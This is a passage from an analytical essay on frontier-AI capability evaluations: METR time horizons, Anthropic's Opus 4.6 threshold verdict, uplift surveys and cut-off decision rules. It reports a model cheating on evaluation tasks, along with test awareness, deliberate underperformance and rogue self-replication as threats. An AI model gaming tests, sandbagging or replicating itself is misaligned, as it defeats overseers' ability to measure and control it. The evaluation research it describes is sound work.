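The follow-up trial weakens the case for ignoring what people report and trusting the original trial. METR (2026) began the follow-up in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those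 surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, which removed the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

The programmers' own estimates were too high in 2025, and by 2026 the trial was probably missing much of the benefit. Developers can often predict the direction of each method's bias, which is more useful than a general ranking of trials above surveys.

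Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware when they are being tested.

### Rules for combining results

Suppose a developer has five tests for one threshold. Each test correctly flags 80% of the models that have reached the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The developer could treat the threshold as reached when at least one test flags the model, when all five do, or when some number in between do.

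| Rule | Crossings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 99.97% | 41% |
| At least two | 99% | 8% |
| At least three | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

Under the "any" rule, a model below the threshold avoids a false alarm only if all five tests come back negative. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a false alarm is 41%. Under the "all" rule, every test has to detect a model that has reached the threshold. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the rule misses about two crossings in three, even though each test alone detects 80% of them.

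The rules in the middle do much better. Requiring two alarms detects more crossings than a single test and raises fewer false alarms. Even so, the "any" rule is reasonable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, because a false alarm then takes a few weeks of work and a missed crossing could be far worse.

#### When tests share their mistakes

Tests of the same model are rarely independent. They often share a scaffold and grading software, and a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may do so on all of them.

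Suppose that in one assessment out of ten, a fault in the shared software makes a capable model fail all five tests. In the other nine, each test detects 89% of crossings, which keeps its overall rate at 80%. The "any" rule then detects only 90% of crossings, so it misses one in ten, compared with about one in 3,000 when the tests are independent. The "all" rule improves from 33% to 50%, because the tests now tend to succeed together. If the five tests always agree, both rules detect 80% of crossings, the same as a single test.

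This is a good reason to prefer different kinds of tests over more tests of the same kind. A sixth test on the same software would add little to the five, but a trial with human users, or an outside team with its own scaffold, could catch the fault that all five share.

#### Weighing and averaging

Counting how many tests raise an alarm treats them all as equally reliable. A developer that knows its tests' error rates can do better by calculating how much more likely each result would be if the model had the ability than if it did not.

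In the invented quiz described earlier, 98 of 100 able models passed, as did 60 of 100 others. A pass is therefore about 1.6 times (98/60) as likely from an able model. The invented novice trial showed no clear benefit for 50 of the able models and 98 of the others, so that result is about half as likely (50/98) from an able model. If the tests err independently, a developer whose model passes the quiz but shows no clear benefit in the trial can multiply the two ratios to get 0.83. If the probability that the model has the ability was 50% before the tests, it falls to 45%.

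So the seemingly contradictory pass and fail have together hardly changed the estimate. The real evidence from mid-2025 is much like this, with strong written scores and an inconclusive laboratory trial, although nobody knows the real error rates.

Averaging the scores would be a mistake here. Suppose a harmful project requires a plan, the right materials and skilled lab work, and a novice using AI has a 95% chance of getting the plan right, 90% for the materials and 5% for the lab work. The average is 63%, which looks alarming, but the chance of succeeding at all three is about 4% if they are independent. With a different model, the 5% might rise to 50% while the other two fell to 70%. The average would stay at 63%, but the chance of succeeding at all three would be about six times as high.

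Averaging makes sense when the tests all sample the same ability, because it cancels out some of the luck in each. Anthropic uses a weighted average for one set of AI research tasks that gives more weight to tasks that are well made and cover skills its researchers need. It treats a score below 0.6 as ruling the ability out, and a score above 0.6 as a reason for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Its largest gains came on tasks that involved prompting or training small language models, so the average rose mostly because of one kind of work. A score that rises this way is acceptable for screening, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that the model could do a researcher's job.

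### The AI research verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Closer scrutiny usually involves expert judgement, which can take account of evidence that has no known error rate, such as the kind of mistake that engineers keep seeing. Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement in February 2026 when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold then in its policy. A model would reach that threshold once it could take over the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic.

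The automated tests could no longer be used to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic tested many versions of the model from different points in its training and counted the best score that any version achieved, which amounts to an "any" rule across versions. The model passed most of the cut-offs. It sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, against a cut-off of fourfold. It fell short on the hardest forecasting task and on the complex part of a compiler-writing test, where it passed 66% of the checks and needed 90%.

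The results also conflicted in a way that no rule for counting alarms could resolve. Anthropic also tracks a lower threshold, for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On the test for that threshold, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems, just below the cut-off of 22.5. Anthropic had probably set the cut-offs on scales that aren't comparable, since taking them all at face value would mean that the model had passed most tests for a researcher's job but failed the test for a day's programming.

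Anthropic needed other evidence because high scores could not confirm the ability, although low ones would have ruled it out. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would probably let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. The company said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's final count was 0 of 16. Staff said the model had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic also looked at how its engineers used the model and found many real tasks that it had failed but that a new researcher would have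 found straightforward.

Anthropic concluded from this that the model had not reached the threshold, but admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the next models would probably cross it. It also wrote the report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required. The only other requirement was a level of security that the model already had, so declaring the threshold reached would have changed little in practice.

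Surveys can add evidence that benchmarks miss. Anthropic complained that its own benchmarks contained only short tasks, and people who work with a model every day know something about how it handles long ones. Transformer's *Going in blind*, published the day after the release, was therefore a little unfair to complain that Anthropic had "resorted to" a survey in place of a rigorous benchmark, when the problem was the design of this particular survey.

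### METR's objections, and the reply

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed that argument between March and April. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the report's evidence did not establish it.

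The most damaging objection is that the survey's lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported a unanimous result. The company needed to know whether the chance was closer to 1% or to 40%, but it couldn't tell from the survey.

METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, given what it had seen in its own trial of programmers. It was especially sceptical of their guesses about how much a model would improve with tools that didn't exist yet.

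The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included the safety level in question, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The follow-up conversations had a similar flaw. Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone among the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure, and rated this a minor issue, along with the sample size. Even if a random sample of 16 had all said no from the start, up to about 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level).

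METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's reasoning that the danger was low if the model could not fully automate research. METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. By November, METR would report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled with people still in charge of the work.

Anthropic's reply, as METR records it, is narrow. Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person never directly answered the question again. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. Those corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not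 make the survey more informative. METR kept its objections to the answer options and to the missing argument about acceleration.

### Right verdicts on weak evidence

METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion because it had evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. By April the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for more than two months, and there were no credible reports that it was automating a field of research. That is decent evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February. Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view at the time in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that the system for making such decisions had broken down.

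A verdict can easily be right even when the published evidence for it is weak. If only one new model in twenty crosses a given threshold, a developer that always announces "not reached" will be right 95% of the time without running any tests. Its record will look excellent until a model does cross, which is the only case in which the tests were needed. For the same reason, the fact that Opus 4.6 turned out not to automate research is only weak evidence that Anthropic's method would have caught a model that could.

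Outsiders could judge the method better if developers stated beforehand what result would change their minds, but in 2025 they seldom did. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports included concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model would be false. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported that its models did not succeed "sufficiently" at professional-level challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never stated what percentage would be sufficient.

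Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 was better in this respect, since it gave numerical cut-offs for most of the automated tests. But the result no longer depended on those tests. It depended on a survey for which Anthropic had set no cut-off, writing only that it would expect a model at the threshold to receive "many" affirmative answers. Opus 4.6 initially received five out of 16, and because "many" was undefined, there is no way to tell whether five was enough.

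A survey can change with every model and still have a numerical cutoff set in advance, so Anthropic's general defence of flexibility, that tests fixed in advance go out of date, doesn't really apply here. METR recommended letting staff give a percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", along with neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. With percentages, Anthropic could have announced before the survey that it would treat the threshold as reached if, for instance, a quarter of the staff put the chance above one half. The first round of answers in February would have met that condition, and Anthropic would then have had to argue publicly for setting it aside.

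## Why does confidence fall when the tasks get longer?

Anthropic fell back on a staff survey partly because its benchmarks contained only short tasks. Long tasks are expensive to build and slow to time, so testers have few of them, and estimates become less certain as models improve. METR's time-horizon measurements show this most clearly because METR publishes the uncertainty along with the estimates.

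### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR staff proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the method.

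1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
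2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computing. METR scores most of this automatically, then looks for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Taking the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.
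4. METR reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × log₂(t / h)))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work unattended. METR (2026) explained this distinction and noted that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a 2-hour task in the suite is one that a new hire could do in 2 hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

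### A worked example

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% success horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. When p is 80%, the exponential term equals one quarter, so k × 3.42 equals the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386, and k = 0.41.

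The curve can then predict success on tasks of any length. Sixteen hours is 1.73 doublings beyond 289 minutes, so the exponential term is about 2 and the predicted success rate is about 33%.

Suppose METR checks that prediction with five 16-hour tasks, and the model completes two. The observed success rate of 40% is close to the prediction, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. A model with a true rate of 33% would complete exactly two of the five about 33% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would do so 31% of the time. The result hardly distinguishes between them, although the second model's horizon is more than three times as long.

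METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its own horizon, always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Repeating such tasks adds little information, so running five tasks six times each doesn't give thirty independent observations. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, METR would need about 96 independent tasks. If each took 16 hours, timing one person once on every task would take 1,536 hours and cost about $230,000 at $150 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

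The logistic formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A figure such as Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon at 80% success is also less secure, because a small change in ability within that range could change the horizon a lot.

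### Too few long tasks, and too few people timed on them

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of them, one fewer than before. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more.

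To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but has little evidence of where it ends. Adding more long tasks helped with Opus 4.5. Its estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the upper end of its interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12.

According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. One of METR's researchers, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said they had made only as many tasks as they needed for acceptable error bars. That was sensible when models failed at most tasks over an hour, but it left little room to measure improvement.

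The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

Errors in the human timings affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain times, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

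The trend is therefore better supported than the level, but a developer with a cut-off in hours needs the level. At a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend. The public data are not enough to tell whether this happened.

### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

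The shortage of long tasks began to seriously affect the results in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR found a mistake in its regularisation, a fitting penalty that favours flatter curves. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

A small change in slope can have this much effect because the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. In the Opus 4.5 example, if the 80% horizon stays at 27 minutes and k rises from 0.41 to 0.45, the 50% horizon falls by roughly a fifth, from 289 minutes to about 228.

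Even after the correction, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee rightly concluded that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but that nobody could say whether its jump above the trend was real.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May and estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The interval extends below 16 hours, and even below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so "at least 16 hours" is not a guaranteed minimum.

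Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the suite was inadequate only for measuring the horizon at 50% success, which he called a low bar, and that it could still measure progress at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data. Which measure is better depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace a researcher needs reliability, but an attacker who can try again after each failure may need only one success in several attempts, so even 50% is stricter than necessary. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

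#### Three scores for one model

In June, OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
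| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | Too low, if the model could have done the task honestly |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Unclear, because the remaining runs are a selected group |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too high, if the model only fooled the scoring |

METR's standard rule is to count a run as a failure if the model exploited a loophole, which makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do. But such a run provides little evidence about whether the model could have completed the task without the loophole. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for the task when it may have done something much easier.

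Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With several long tasks gone, little data remained to show where the curve should fall. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The model may also have cheated most on the tasks that were hardest to do honestly, in which case the remaining runs would overstate its ability.

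According to R&D World, METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers "a robust measurement". More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around each figure, but they wouldn't settle how to treat cheating. For that, METR would need scoring that a model can't fool, or a way to get the model to attempt the tasks honestly.

### What this does to a threshold for long autonomous work

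METR had successfully used time horizons to rule out dangers. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for two dangers, automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. METR also relied on the model's design and training incentives not having changed in important ways.

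Now suppose a developer has a threshold for AI that can carry out a week's research work alone, and uses a 50% horizon of 40 hours as its cut-off. (The cut-off is invented.)

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Below 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January estimate | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | Not established |
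| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | Not established |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | Not established |

The suite could rule out the ability in Opus 4.5 but no longer in Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. A high score could not have shown that a model has the ability either, even with a narrow interval. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that they also involve no other people or AI agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That is too strong when a low score is used to rule out an ability, because a model that can't finish a tidy 3-hour task is very unlikely to manage a messy week-long one. His objection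 is much stronger against treating a 40-hour score as proof that a model can do a week of a researcher's work.

### Longer tasks

METR published a new task suite on 20 November in a report by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, by METR's estimates, the added tasks take people far longer than those in the old suite, and that some are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

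These figures are second-hand and have no confidence interval, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra would pass the hypothetical 40-hour cut-off. Still, the new suite has restored some room to measure stronger models. Its reliability depends on how METR determined the human completion times, since a week-long task is even harder to time than a 16-hour one.

The open-ended tasks may be more useful for judging a research threshold. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore have a week-long time horizon on work that a program can check and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

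### Simulated networks

For cyberattacks, testers can build a range, an imitation of an organisation's computer network, and give the model a goal deep inside it. The attack is one long task, but it has natural stages, so testers can see how far the model got even if it doesn't finish.

Suppose an attack has 30 steps and each depends on the one before. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack in 4% of runs, and one that succeeds 95% of the time completes it in 21%. In five runs each, both might well fail every time. But the weaker model gets through 9 steps on average before its first failure and the stronger one 15, and a modest number of runs can reveal that difference.

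That makes a range a more efficient test than a set of pass-or-fail tasks, though the steps are rarely equally hard, and one unusually hard step can stop every model at the same place. A range also tests a model only on the network its builders thought of. If nobody is defending that network, a completed attack doesn't establish that the model would get past a company's security team. It is still good evidence for the cyber threshold, but it helps very little in judging a threshold about research.

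### Watching real work

Developers can also look at how often AI succeeds at the work their own staff give it. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the estimated success rate of the company's agents had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

Applied to the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the logistic formula gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. That is substantial growth, but it started far below the working week attributed to GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite.

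Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam extrapolated these estimates from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index, which may account for part of the gap. He also accepts that METR's times, which come from people new to each task, might be up to ten times as long as those of an expert in that particular work. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

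Real work has no maximum difficulty, and nobody has to write the tasks. But staff choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as models improve. OpenAI gives this warning about its own figures, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate understates the improvement if researchers delegate harder work every month, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that the agents fail.

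The overall rate also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Such failures are evidence that models can't replace someone in the whole job. They are weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because careful elicitation may bring out much more than ordinary use does.

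Developers still have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol had not. A saturated evaluation suite can't separate two strong models like these, so a developer needs a measure that still can.

### Measuring uplift

Measuring uplift doesn't require knowing how long a task AI can do alone. For a threshold about the speed of research, uplift is also closer to what the developer wants to know, but measuring it requires estimating what the same people would have done without AI.

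Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Weighing the agents against specific resources probably makes people think harder than guessing a multiplier does, although the trade was hypothetical.

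METR has also tried comparing costs using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

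This measure has no pass mark to saturate, and a model gets credit for a small improvement. But METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and has so far tried only one contest, which people had already optimised heavily. Uplift also leaves out one of the dangers that long-task tests exist to detect, which is that a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Such a model would be dangerous even if it didn't speed up anyone's research.

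## How should a fixed cut-off be applied when the estimate lies close to it?

METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at 2. More data would narrow the interval, but each new data point is a new model, and Anthropic has to decide about safeguards in the meantime. To decide sensibly, a developer needs to know how likely the true figure is to be above the threshold and how serious a mistake in either direction would be.

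### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the threshold has been crossed. F is what the developer loses in a false alarm by adding safeguards it didn't need. M is the harm those safeguards would have prevented in a missed crossing.

If the developer acts, it wastes F with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

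p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 50%. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, the developer should act when that probability is above 10%.

Estimating M is the hard part. In an invented example, the safeguards cost $50 million, and a missed crossing adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $900 billion disaster. The expected loss is $900 million. If the safeguards would halve that risk, M is $450 million, nine times F. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, M is only $45 million, and the developer should wait until p is above 53%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster to within a factor of ten, so the formula gives only rough guidance.

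M also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 but counts only a tenth of the public's losses will also wait for 53%. Publishing F and M, even as rough ranges, would let outsiders see whether a company had discounted the public's losses.

### The chance that 1.9 is really more than 2

It makes sense to use a logarithmic scale for multiples, where every doubling is the same distance. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030, so the interval is 0.624 wide. A 95% interval from a normal (bell-shaped) curve spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.159. The cut-off of 2 is 0.051 above the estimate of 1.9 on this scale, or about a third of a standard error. If the curve is centred on 1.9, about 37% of it lies above 2.

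But even on this scale, the middle of the interval is √(1.5 × 2.8), or 2.05, not 1.9. A curve centred on 2.05 has about 56% of its area above 2. A lopsided curve, with half its area on each side of 1.9 and a longer upper tail that reaches 2.8, has about 40% above 2. The lopsided curve is the most natural reading if 1.9 is the median of METR's calculation.

A technicality therefore determines whether the company has "probably" crossed the line, but it has little effect on whether the company should act. If the probability of a crossing is 37%, acting leads to less expected harm whenever a missed crossing is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

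#### What the calculation assumes

A confidence interval doesn't by itself give the probability that the true value is above 2. Treating it as a probability curve assumes a flat prior on the logarithmic scale, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst thought an acceleration between 1 and 2 was as likely as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8.

Few people who follow AI believed that. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose a sceptic's 95% range for the speed-up ran from 0.8 to 2 before the assessment. Combining that range with METR's result, weighting each by its precision, gives an estimate of 1.67 and a 9% chance that the speed-up is above 2. So a reasonable sceptic could use the same data and arrive at a probability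 just below a 10% cut-off.

The probability also depends on which models the analysis includes. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. If that estimate were as precise as the 1.9, the chance of being above 2 would be about 1%. A lab that gave the two analyses equal weight would put the chance at 19%, which is still enough to act on if M is nine times F.

Under this rule, an imprecise test can trigger action when a precise one would not. If the interval around 1.4 were twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value is above 2 would rise from 1% to 13%. A developer whose estimate is below the line therefore has a reason to measure more precisely, which it would not have if it only compared its central estimate with the line.

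METR also lists non-statistical reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress in 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index favours tasks with checkable answers. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or because the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. These possibilities widen the range of plausible values without clearly shifting it. When the estimate is this close to the cut-off, the wider range brings the probability of a crossing nearer to 50%.

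#### Acting and declaring

In August, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The implied probability that the threshold had been crossed was therefore below one half. If it was 40%, for example, acting as though the threshold had not been crossed had the lower expected harm only if a missed crossing was less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

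Anthropic could reply that its policy doesn't include this rule. The test in the policy is whether the company observes or expects a doubling, and most people would take "expect" to mean that a doubling is more likely than not. If the company puts the probability at 40%, it can then honestly answer "not met". The rule is a way to decide when to add safeguards, and doesn't determine whether the threshold has been crossed. A company that thinks it probably hasn't reached a threshold can still have good reason to prepare as if it had.

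### Two people can agree on 1.9 and disagree on the verdict

METR's researchers estimated that increased use of AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If the old rate of progress is 1, the acceleration added 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.72.

Whether this matters depends on the wording of the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. On that description, AI has to cause the whole doubling, and 1.72 falls well short. The measured acceleration would have to reach 2.25 for AI's 80% share to equal a doubling by itself (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). But the policy itself requires only that AI plausibly account for a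 substantial part of the doubling. Eighty per cent is surely substantial, so the threshold for measured acceleration stays at 2.

| What the wording requires of AI | Measured acceleration needed | Chance of being above it |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial part of the doubling | 2 | 37% to 56% |
| The whole doubling, with AI's share at 80% | 2.25 | 14% to 28% |
| The whole doubling, with AI's share at 60% | 2.67 | 2% to 5% |

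The lower figure in each range comes from the curve centred on 1.9, and the higher from the curve centred on 2.05. Two people could accept every number METR measured, yet one could put the chance of a crossing at 2% and the other at 56%, because they read one clause differently and disagree about a share that METR called a guess. A larger benchmark or a narrower interval would do little to reduce their disagreement.

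Anthropic has already had to clarify the same threshold once. Version 3.0 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold referred to the rate of progress.

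The two readings give very different answers. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and he assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If he is right, Anthropic had crossed the threshold by June on the productivity reading, while people were still arguing in November about whether it had done so on the other reading.

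Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. That may be true of what the company had meant, but the threshold changed a lot for anyone who had understood the sentence the other way. The wording changed again later, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the updated threshold.

### Guard bands

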